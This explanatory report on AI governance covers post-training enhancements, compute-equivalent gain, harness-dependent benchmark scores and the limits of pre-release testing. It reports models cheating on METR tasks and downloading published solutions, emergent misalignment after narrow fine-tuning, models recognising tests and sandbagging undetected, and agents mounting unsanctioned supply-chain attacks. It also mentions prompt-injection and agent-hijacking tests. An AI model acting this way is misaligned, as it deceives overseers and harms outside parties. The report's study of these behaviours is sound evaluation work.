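Some fine-tuning methods leave most of the model unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of extra numbers that engineers can attach to the original weights or remove. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 techniques, including LoRA, by six properties: what changes, why, what data the change requires, how long it lasts, how much of the model it affects, and which types of model it suits. LoRA,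 for instance, needs only a small set of labelled examples, and its effect is permanent unless engineers swap out the added part.

Changes that work in the same way can need different amounts of review, depending on how long they last and how many people they affect. Typing instructions into a chatbot and connecting it to a database of documents both add text to what the model reads. But the instructions may last for one request, while a company may maintain the database for all its customers for years, so a reviewer has much more reason to examine the database.

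Afdideh and colleagues separate the taxonomy from the decision about which changes need a new review, which they say depends on the product's purpose, its risks and the applicable rules. They also leave out filters on a model's output, because a filter doesn't modify the model. A reviewer using the taxonomy as a checklist would have to add output filters.

### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) gives the first systematic estimate of how much post-training enhancements can improve a finished model. These are techniques that make the model more capable without training it again from the start. Different enhancements help with different tasks, and a five-point gain may be harder to achieve on a maths test than on a reading test, so the paper converts each improvement into the amount of extra training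 that would have produced it.

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training computation to match the enhancement. In principle, researchers calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*.
2. Measure its performance again with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the computation *C′* that would be needed to reach the improved performance without the enhancement.
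4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' published results instead of running their own experiments, and they could often calculate only a minimum gain. Toolformer, a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computation. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. Toolformer also had a translation tool, but its translations did not improve significantly, so the gain there was about 1, meaning no improvement.

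The table gives some of their other estimates. The one-time cost is a share of the computation used in the original training.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a web browser | About 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | About 9 on some maths tests | None | Up to 10 times |
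| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths problems | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Having a model search through and test many possible solutions | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on easier tests, over 67 on harder ones | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training computation, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The computing for GPT-4's training cost an estimated $50 million, and 0.01% of that is $5,000. Even with wages included, far more organisations can afford to improve such a model than to build one.

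### An improvement that a legal threshold misses

Suppose a law requires extra checks on any model trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations (individual calculations). A developer trains a model with 10^25 operations, so the law doesn't apply. The developer then fine-tunes the model to use a web browser, which takes another 1%, or 10^23 operations. The total is now 1.01 × 10^25, about a third of the threshold, so the law still doesn't apply.

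If adding the browser tool produces a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on a test of research questions, the model performs on that test like one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. A developer who got the same result through a larger training run would have crossed the training-compute threshold and had to undergo the checks, but adding the tool doesn't cross it, whether the developer or a customer builds the tool.

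Some changes need even less computation. Afdideh and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg's argument that thresholds may miss techniques such as editing particular facts stored in a model. These techniques use negligible computation but can substantially alter how the model behaves.

A training-computation threshold might still be a useful rough guide to how good a model can become. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares models fresh from the first stage of training with models that developers have trained further. Some of the fresh models scored lower than others trained with less computation. But the best performance that developers reached after further training rose consistently with the computation used in the first stage. Training computation may therefore predict the best performance a model can eventually reach better than it predicts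 the model's first test results.

### The limits of the measure

A compute-equivalent gain applies to one test. The model in the example performs like a much larger one on research questions, but it may be no better at chemistry or chess. More training usually improves many abilities together, so a gain of 5 on one test improves the model less overall than training it with five times the compute.

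The estimated gain from an enhancement, expressed as the equivalent multiple of training computation, can also be high because extra training barely helps on that test. Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed that scores rise by equal amounts each time training computation multiplies by the same factor. In one case, 200 times the computation had raised a score by 20 points and the enhancement raised it by 8, so the gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8. When extra training has little effect, the denominator of the exponent is small and the estimate becomes very large. This method gave a gain of 1,200,000 for one maths test, and the researchers considered some of these estimates implausibly high.

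Some enhancements can't be measured by comparing the enhanced model with a larger or longer-trained one. For example, researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and the web, and it planned and carried out chemical syntheses. A model that can only produce text can't operate the equipment, however long it is trained. Yet a reviewer would probably care more about this kind of change than about a better score on an existing test.

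The published results may also overstate the gains from enhancements, since inventors have a reason to report the tests on which their technique does best. The gains probably don't multiply when enhancements are combined. Two enhancements with gains of 5 and 9 may not give a gain of 45 together, because they may fix the same mistakes.

### Estimates since 2023

Since the 2023 study, developers have found a much more general enhancement than the ones it covered. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, go through extra training that teaches them to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, compares these models with the ones they were probably developed from. The researchers fitted a curve relating training computation to test scores, then used it to estimate how much ordinary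 training would have been needed to match the reasoning model.

On difficult science questions, o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Across several tests and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models most likely used less than 20% more training computation than the original models. Data from Anthropic's models suggested that extra training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which would make each worth a factor of roughly three. Only about 10% of the tests on which Epoch AI could compare models showed essentially no improvement, so this enhancement was broader than most.

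These numbers are rough because Epoch AI had to guess which models shared an origin and had few data points for each curve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an even rougher figure, Anthropic's informal estimate that post-training enhancements are equivalent to tripling the computation each year. At that rate, two years of new techniques would be equivalent to a ninefold increase. But the estimate describes frontier progress, and an older model may not be able to use every new technique.

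### One model, two harnesses, two scores

The clearest recent example of what a harness can do comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games with no instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and they score higher for using fewer moves. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

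The harnesses differed mainly in what the model could carry forward from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long (compaction).

Astra also has a setting for how much it reasons before each move. The two headline scores came from different settings, so the full results give a fairer comparison.

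| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At the high setting, changing the harness raised the score by 45 points and cut the cost of the test from about $41,000 to about $19,000. The Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning also scored higher than the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. On this test, access to earlier reasoning helped more than additional reasoning did.

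Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% differ because the test conditions changed, not because the model improved. Measuring progress between models requires using the same harness. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many articles, including one of TNW's own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%.

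ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it tests each model under the same conditions. The higher score is more useful to a reviewer who wants to know what customers will be able to do, because OpenAI uses the same memory features in its own products.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, which let the model write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted guards' movements. A reviewer who approves a tool for running code is therefore, in effect, approving any tool the model can write with it.

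### How much harnesses usually matter

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one harness and 34% with another. For o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the gap was nearly 48 points. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), better access to tools consistently improved results on computer security tasks, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

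Swapping one good harness for another may change results very little. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used programming harnesses, then repeated runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest problems, switching harnesses changed about 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set, the harnesses scored within five points of each other in eight of twelve comparisons. The larger gaps depended on the model. OpenCode, one of the harnesses, trailed by eight or nine points with one model and led by 14 with another.

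*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar exception. It compares three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks, and one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two.

The performance of newer models may depend less on the choice of harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published results on a programming test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the problems, depending on the harness. Results for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%.

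These findings are compatible if the large gaps appear when a harness lacks something the task requires. Astra was unlikely to play well when it lost its reasoning after each move. The three harnesses that Liu and Han tested all let a model read files, edit them and run commands, so switching between them gave the models little they lacked.

Liu and Han report that popular programming harnesses release more than two new versions a day, and cite a study in which 35 successive versions of one harness brought no significant improvement when the model stayed the same. A re-review trigger based on what the harness adds to the model, such as longer memory, web access or control of a machine, would prompt far fewer reviews of trivial changes than one that applied to every new version.

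Even if reviewers tested a model with an addition such as web access, they would have to look at how the model used it. When Liu and Han first gave their models web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution in 71% of their attempts. Doing so meant they could complete more of the tasks without being any better at programming. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access.

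### More computing for each answer

A model can often do more if it works for longer, even with no change to its weights or tools. Developers and customers pay for this work by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular gave models far larger token budgets than evaluators usually do. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60.

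The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds around 5.4 points. If a developer required stronger safeguards at a 20% success rate, the model would reach that threshold at about 14 million tokens, but an evaluation that stopped at 2 million would measure only 5%.

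Newer models benefited more from the extra computing budget than older ones, which often got stuck early and did not recover. The result concerns computer security, and AISI notes that it may not hold for all software tasks. It does mean that a released model can become more dangerous in practice as computing gets cheaper, because more people can afford longer runs.

Further training and extra computing can partly replace each other. *Thomson* (2026) reports that further training raised the average score of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B to 71.9%, while using four times as much computing on each answer raised the original model's score to 71.2%. The extra computing added about six points to the original model but only two to the further-trained one, which supports the suspicion that gains from different enhancements overlap.

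### Safeguards and users' knowledge

A safeguard usually restricts what people can get from a model without removing the underlying ability. When a developer loosens a filter, users can do more with the model, though its test scores may stay the same. If reviewers approve a model with a filter that blocks requests for help breaking into computers, and the developer later relaxes the filter for security researchers, the reviewers have not approved the model with the relaxed filter, even though its weights are identical.

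It therefore matters whether evaluators had the safeguards switched on. In one test without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the newer model. A result like that helps estimate what would happen if the safeguards failed or somebody removed them, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users would see the behaviour.

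People can also draw new capabilities from a model without altering it. Step-by-step reasoning began partly as a prompting technique. Researchers found that a model answered maths problems better if the prompt included a few worked solutions. Anyone who read about the technique could try it on existing models the same day, without fine-tuning them.

A released model's capabilities can surprise even its developer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's investigation of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July, when the model was already on sale. OpenAI found that the official harness was discarding the model's reasoning after each move and, once the record grew long enough, its oldest moves too. Turning on two existing settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as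 many tokens to answer. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

ChatGPT already used those settings, so its customers had been getting the better version all along. If a reviewer had relied on the 13.3%, they should have reopened the review because what people knew from the test had changed, even though no one had updated the model.

An outside company, Strands Agents, has claimed a still larger jump. Its *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness with the model's existing score of 30.16%. Strands Agents was testing a product it promotes, and a score on the public games would not be comparable with one on ARC Prize's private set. If the result holds up, though, a company with no access to the weights more than tripled a released model's score.

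### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in areas unrelated to the training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The original model rarely wrote such code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia.

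The researchers then asked it about unrelated subjects. On one set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to people or otherwise contrary to what its developers wanted. For instance, it claimed that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions. The researchers had selected these questions, so the 20% figure doesn't mean that one in five ordinary conversations would go wrong.

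Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They also found it in Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. According to Nature Asia, it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another. Reviewers therefore can't rely only on tests of the subject a model was fine-tuned on. A company that fine-tuned a model on programming and then tested only its programming could miss the change entirely.

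Later work has found the effect to be less regular than the original result might suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It tended to be more severe in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity (1 would be a perfect match). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open-weight models and thirteen training datasets, finds no clear relationship with size. The two studies used different models and measurements, and the second trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so chance may have hidden a pattern. The second study also found that deception increased particularly consistently and that every model became less coherent.

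Details of the training data, such as answer length, also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but it traced most of this effect to a difference in answer length between the two datasets. With the lengths matched, further training could repeatedly push the models into and out of misalignment. A reviewer could therefore be misled by a fix that had mostly taught the model to write longer or shorter answers.

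*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* finds that models usually learn the intended task before they become misaligned, so stopping the training early is a fairly simple precaution. It avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. But it requires testing versions saved partway through, which customers of a company's fine-tuning service may be unable to do. They can instead train the model in smaller steps, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

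## What testing before release can and cannot show

Reviewers of a general-purpose model rely mostly on tests that the developer and a few outside organisations run before release. These tests are better at revealing a dangerous ability than at ruling one out, and customers may later give the model better tools and more computing power than the testers did.

### How testers evaluate a model

Testers begin by choosing an ability that could do serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine, including breaking into computers, deceiving people, obtaining weapons and building other AI systems. Capability evaluations measure whether a model could cause such harm, while alignment evaluations measure whether it tends to. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm,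 assuming that somebody misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself.

The testers then build tasks that stand in for the harm. The UK's AISI can't let a model attack a real company, so it builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. It had earlier adapted public hacking puzzles, in which a player exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

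Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. If they stopped at the model's first refusal, they would learn about its safeguards but little about its abilities, so they often switch off filters, let the model reason at length and give it a large token budget. OpenAI describes one such test in which AISI also connected models to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

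Finally, reviewers compare the results with a threshold, which developers often define in words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability as one at which a suitably equipped model can, largely by itself, find previously unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to exploit them. No test score corresponds exactly to "many" or "well-protected", so someone has to interpret the results. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company used expert assessments as well as its own tests when it concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out this level in Astra.

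### Safety margins

If reviewers wait until a model reaches the threshold, they may act too late, because people will probably find ways to get more out of it after release. A safety margin is the gap reviewers leave below the threshold to allow for these later gains.

When METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, assessed GPT-5, it judged that "further incremental development" of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves out of control. When OpenAI later built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether the new model was still an incremental improvement. It looked for important changes in the model's design, its training incentives and what it was able to act on, and found none. METR had to examine the new model to know that its earlier judgement still held.

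Reviewers can also express a margin as a number. Suppose they require stronger safeguards once a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks. In the example from AISI's work on token budgets, each doubling of the budget added about 5.4 percentage points to the score. If the reviewers act at 12% instead, the eight-point margin covers about one and a half doublings, or nearly three times as much computing per task. To cover ten times as much, they would need a margin of about 18 points and would have to act on any model that scored more than 2%, including many that would never become dangerous.

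That calculation allows only for larger budgets. A better harness could also use up the margin, and do so suddenly. For example, two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games. Reviewers can look at how much past techniques added, but they can't know what techniques people will invent later.

A developer's own updates are equally hard to predict. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, which completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower. A month later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

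AISI has also underestimated how quickly models would improve. It spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Anyone who sets a margin also has to forecast how quickly models will improve, usually without having built the test.

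### How much 3,000 clean runs can prove

Suppose testers run a model 3,000 times and it never does anything dangerous. The 3/*n* rule from the hospital booking example puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.1%. The rule comes from the chance of seeing no failures at all. If the model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, that chance is (1 − *p*)^3000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

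*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, the test would find no failures less than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence means here. But if people then use the model 10 million times, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

More testing only slowly lowers the failure rate that testers can rule out. To show that the model would fail no more than once in 10 million uses, the testers would need about 30 million runs without a failure. At $10 each, the average cost of AISI's longer runs on hacking tasks, the runs would cost $300 million.

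The calculation also assumes that each run provides new information. If testers run 100 scenarios 30 times each, they have 3,000 runs, but the 30 runs of a scenario may all turn out much the same. In the worst case, they have only 100 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 3%.

The runs also have to resemble real use, which is difficult when some users are looking for failures. In one of OpenAI's tests, attackers hid malicious instructions in material an AI agent would read, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks, compared with 96.23% for an earlier model. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, someone who tried 1,000 times would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

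The same failure rate is easier to accept for a weapon that an army uses rarely and in known conditions. If an army fired 500 of the tank-hunting munitions described earlier, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean an average of 0.5 failures. Testers could try the munition on the terrain and against the decoys described in its approval, and commanders would have to use it only in those conditions.

In practice, no army would use up 3,000 munitions in trials, so its statistical evidence would be weaker than an AI developer's. Its engineers can partly make up for this by testing each part separately, but an AI developer has no list of the model's abilities to test. Once the developer updates the model, the 3,000 runs are tests of a version no longer in service, and nobody knows how much of the result applies to the new one.

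### METR's three results for one model

A test can also give very different results depending on how testers score it. METR tries to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

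In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or breaks the task's rules instead of solving the problem. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

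| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

None of the three ways to count cheating attempts is clearly right. Counting them as failures may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

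If a developer required stronger safeguards at 40 hours, roughly a working week, Sol would have passed under METR's standard method and failed under the other two. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be correct, but it drew little on the time-horizon test, which was supposed to supply the evidence.

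The problem isn't limited to one model or one organisation. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations. Reviewers can at least set the scoring rule before they see the results, so that nobody picks a rule because its result is convenient.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a munition, a language model may behave differently in a test than in use, even under the same conditions, because it can pick up signs that it is being tested. Shevlane and colleagues listed this ability among nine dangerous capabilities in 2023. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that models could recognise tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even 3,000 test runs without a failure may reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere.

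Tests are hard to disguise. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, an AI agent in a sealed-off test environment worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of a person operating the system and reconstructed part of its research history. AISI had taken some steps to prevent this.

Recognising a test could make a model behave worse as well as better. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put Astra in simulations in which another AI model played the computer systems and the people. They thought some of Astra's attacks might have happened because it had noticed it was in a simulation. In its written reasoning, Astra sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation and sometimes claimed errors that weren't there. At other times it described a simulated software developer as a real person and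 attacked anyway.

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. Even so, METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. A clean result is therefore hard to interpret, because it could come from either a well-behaved model or one that hides what it does.

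Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to explain that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing.

### How much time and access testers get

Outside testers depend on developers for access. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR much more than an ordinary customer gets: the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, instructions for using OpenAI's harness, and answers to questions about risk. METR also wanted to know whether models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR considered this impossible to check in a traditional pre-release evaluation because it requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

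METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood the review to be about trade secrets, and reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block risk conclusions that relied on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If a review gate relies on work like this, its decision-maker needs a right to see the results, and the developer should not be able to revoke that right.

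Testers also have little time before release. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and began releasing the model 27 days later, on 3 September. Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy range took a median of 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Twenty-seven days may therefore be enough to run an existing test many times, but AISI had needed five months to build Zero Energy, and it did not publish Astra's result until December. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum length for pre-release testing, including the time given to outside testers.

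Some faults take longer to find, even when testers start early. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI learned how the system was built and later found two new security flaws while testing the released product. Its staff first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws. After further work, they combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time.

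### What tests have caught

Despite these limits, tests have revealed dangerous abilities before most people could use them. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it generally. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could do a year earlier. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step test. It averaged 22 steps across its ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

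The range was easier to attack than many real networks because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access. But the model was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so AISI had not found the most the model could do.

AISI's work on Astra examined what a model chooses to do, and was partly prompted by an accident. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking sustained action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software the target relies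 on. The agents had internet access and fewer safeguards because AISI wanted to see everything they could do, so the elicitation itself put outsiders at risk.

Souly and colleagues tested Astra for this kind of behaviour before its public release, this time without a connection to real systems. They wrote 100 scenarios in which a model faced a difficult hacking exercise, its earlier attempts had failed, and the internet appeared to be available by mistake. They ran each scenario five times with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to outside software in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios, never did.

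Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks on outside targets. On a set of ten scenarios chosen because Astra often misbehaved in them, it attacked outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. When the instructions added that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, this fell to 4 of 49. Astra requested permission in 82% of runs on these scenarios. It always got the same automatic message to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that message as approval.

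These figures don't predict how often customers would see such attacks, because the scenarios were unusual and OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. But they show why reviewers shouldn't rely on a single average. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's programming tasks and found about half as many serious warnings for Astra as for Sol. Both results can be true if Astra behaves better than Sol in ordinary work and worse when it is stuck on a hacking exercise.

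The evaluation also tested for a known failure. AISI might never have written these scenarios if its own test had not gone wrong in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI called spotting new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question".

### Is a failed test more informative than a passed one?

One reply to all these limits is that a test can still show that a model has a capability, even if it can't show that the model lacks one. A model that breaks into a network has shown it can break into that network, whatever the testers missed, but a model that fails might have succeeded if they had asked differently.

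*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports no successful attacks by the model on fully hardened targets. In December 2026, AISI reported that the same model had taken over Zero Energy, a hardened network, in every run it completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of completed runs as 11. The results don't contradict each other, because the targets were different. But treating Irregular's result as the limit of Astra's ability would have set that limit too low.

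A failed test can also overstate the danger a model poses. In Zero Energy, a setup error gave the models more access than AISI had intended, some of Windows' security features were off, and no security team was watching. Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is, as METR's figure of over 270 hours shows. Epoch AI describes sceptics who note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. That is a fair warning against equating a test score with real-world damage, though safeguards and a shortage of determined attackers might also explain why no catastrophe followed.

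The value of a passed test depends on how likely the testers were to find a dangerous ability if the model had one. Suppose reviewers think there is a 30% chance that it does. Their test would detect the ability 80% of the time if present and raise a false alarm 5% of the time if absent. The table shows how the result should change their estimate, both at that detection rate and if poor elicitation reduces it to 40%.

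| Detection rate | Chance the model has the ability after a failed test | After a passed test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87% | 8% |
| 40% | 77% | 21% |

Better elicitation makes both results more informative, but it matters more for a pass. Passing a strong test lowers the chance that the model has the capability from 30% to 8%, while passing a weak one lowers it only to 20%. Reviewers rarely know the detection rate, so they should look for evidence of how hard the testers tried, such as the token budget, the harness and whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. A failed test is also easier to check, because someone can read the record of what the model did and look for cheating or a setup error.

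If a model fails a test and the result holds up under this check, reviewers can therefore refuse release or require stronger safeguards. Similarly, after its tests led it to rate Astra Critical, OpenAI set out safeguards against malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself. Reviewers would then have to test the safeguards too. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests in one cyber evaluation, compared with 59% for Sol, but that it complied with the rest and might refuse to help people trying to fix security flaws.

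A passed test can support a limited approval that covers one version of a system with a stated harness, computing budget and set of safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues recommend releasing a model gradually as evidence of its safety accumulates. They also recommend evaluating it after release, because users will find new applications and developers will update it. If the first stage allowed only 100,000 uses, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about 100 failures, compared with 10,000 over 10 million uses. Investigators could examine each failure they detected before the developer gave more people access.

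## When AI developers' own rules require a new review

After reviewers approve one version of a model, someone has to decide when a later version needs a new approval. For the most advanced models, developers have mostly set the rules for this themselves, in voluntary policies called safety frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The early frameworks set numerical limits on how much a model could improve before it needed new tests. Newer versions rely more on words such as "significantly", which each company interprets for itself.

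### From fourfold jumps to "significantly more capable"

In its original policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training. Effective compute is roughly the computing needed to produce the same model without improvements in training techniques. Anthropic also committed to testing every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

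The 2023 policy also covered new knowledge about an unchanged model. If Anthropic discovered that its tests had underestimated a released model and that the model had reached a threshold, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check whether existing uses were dangerous.

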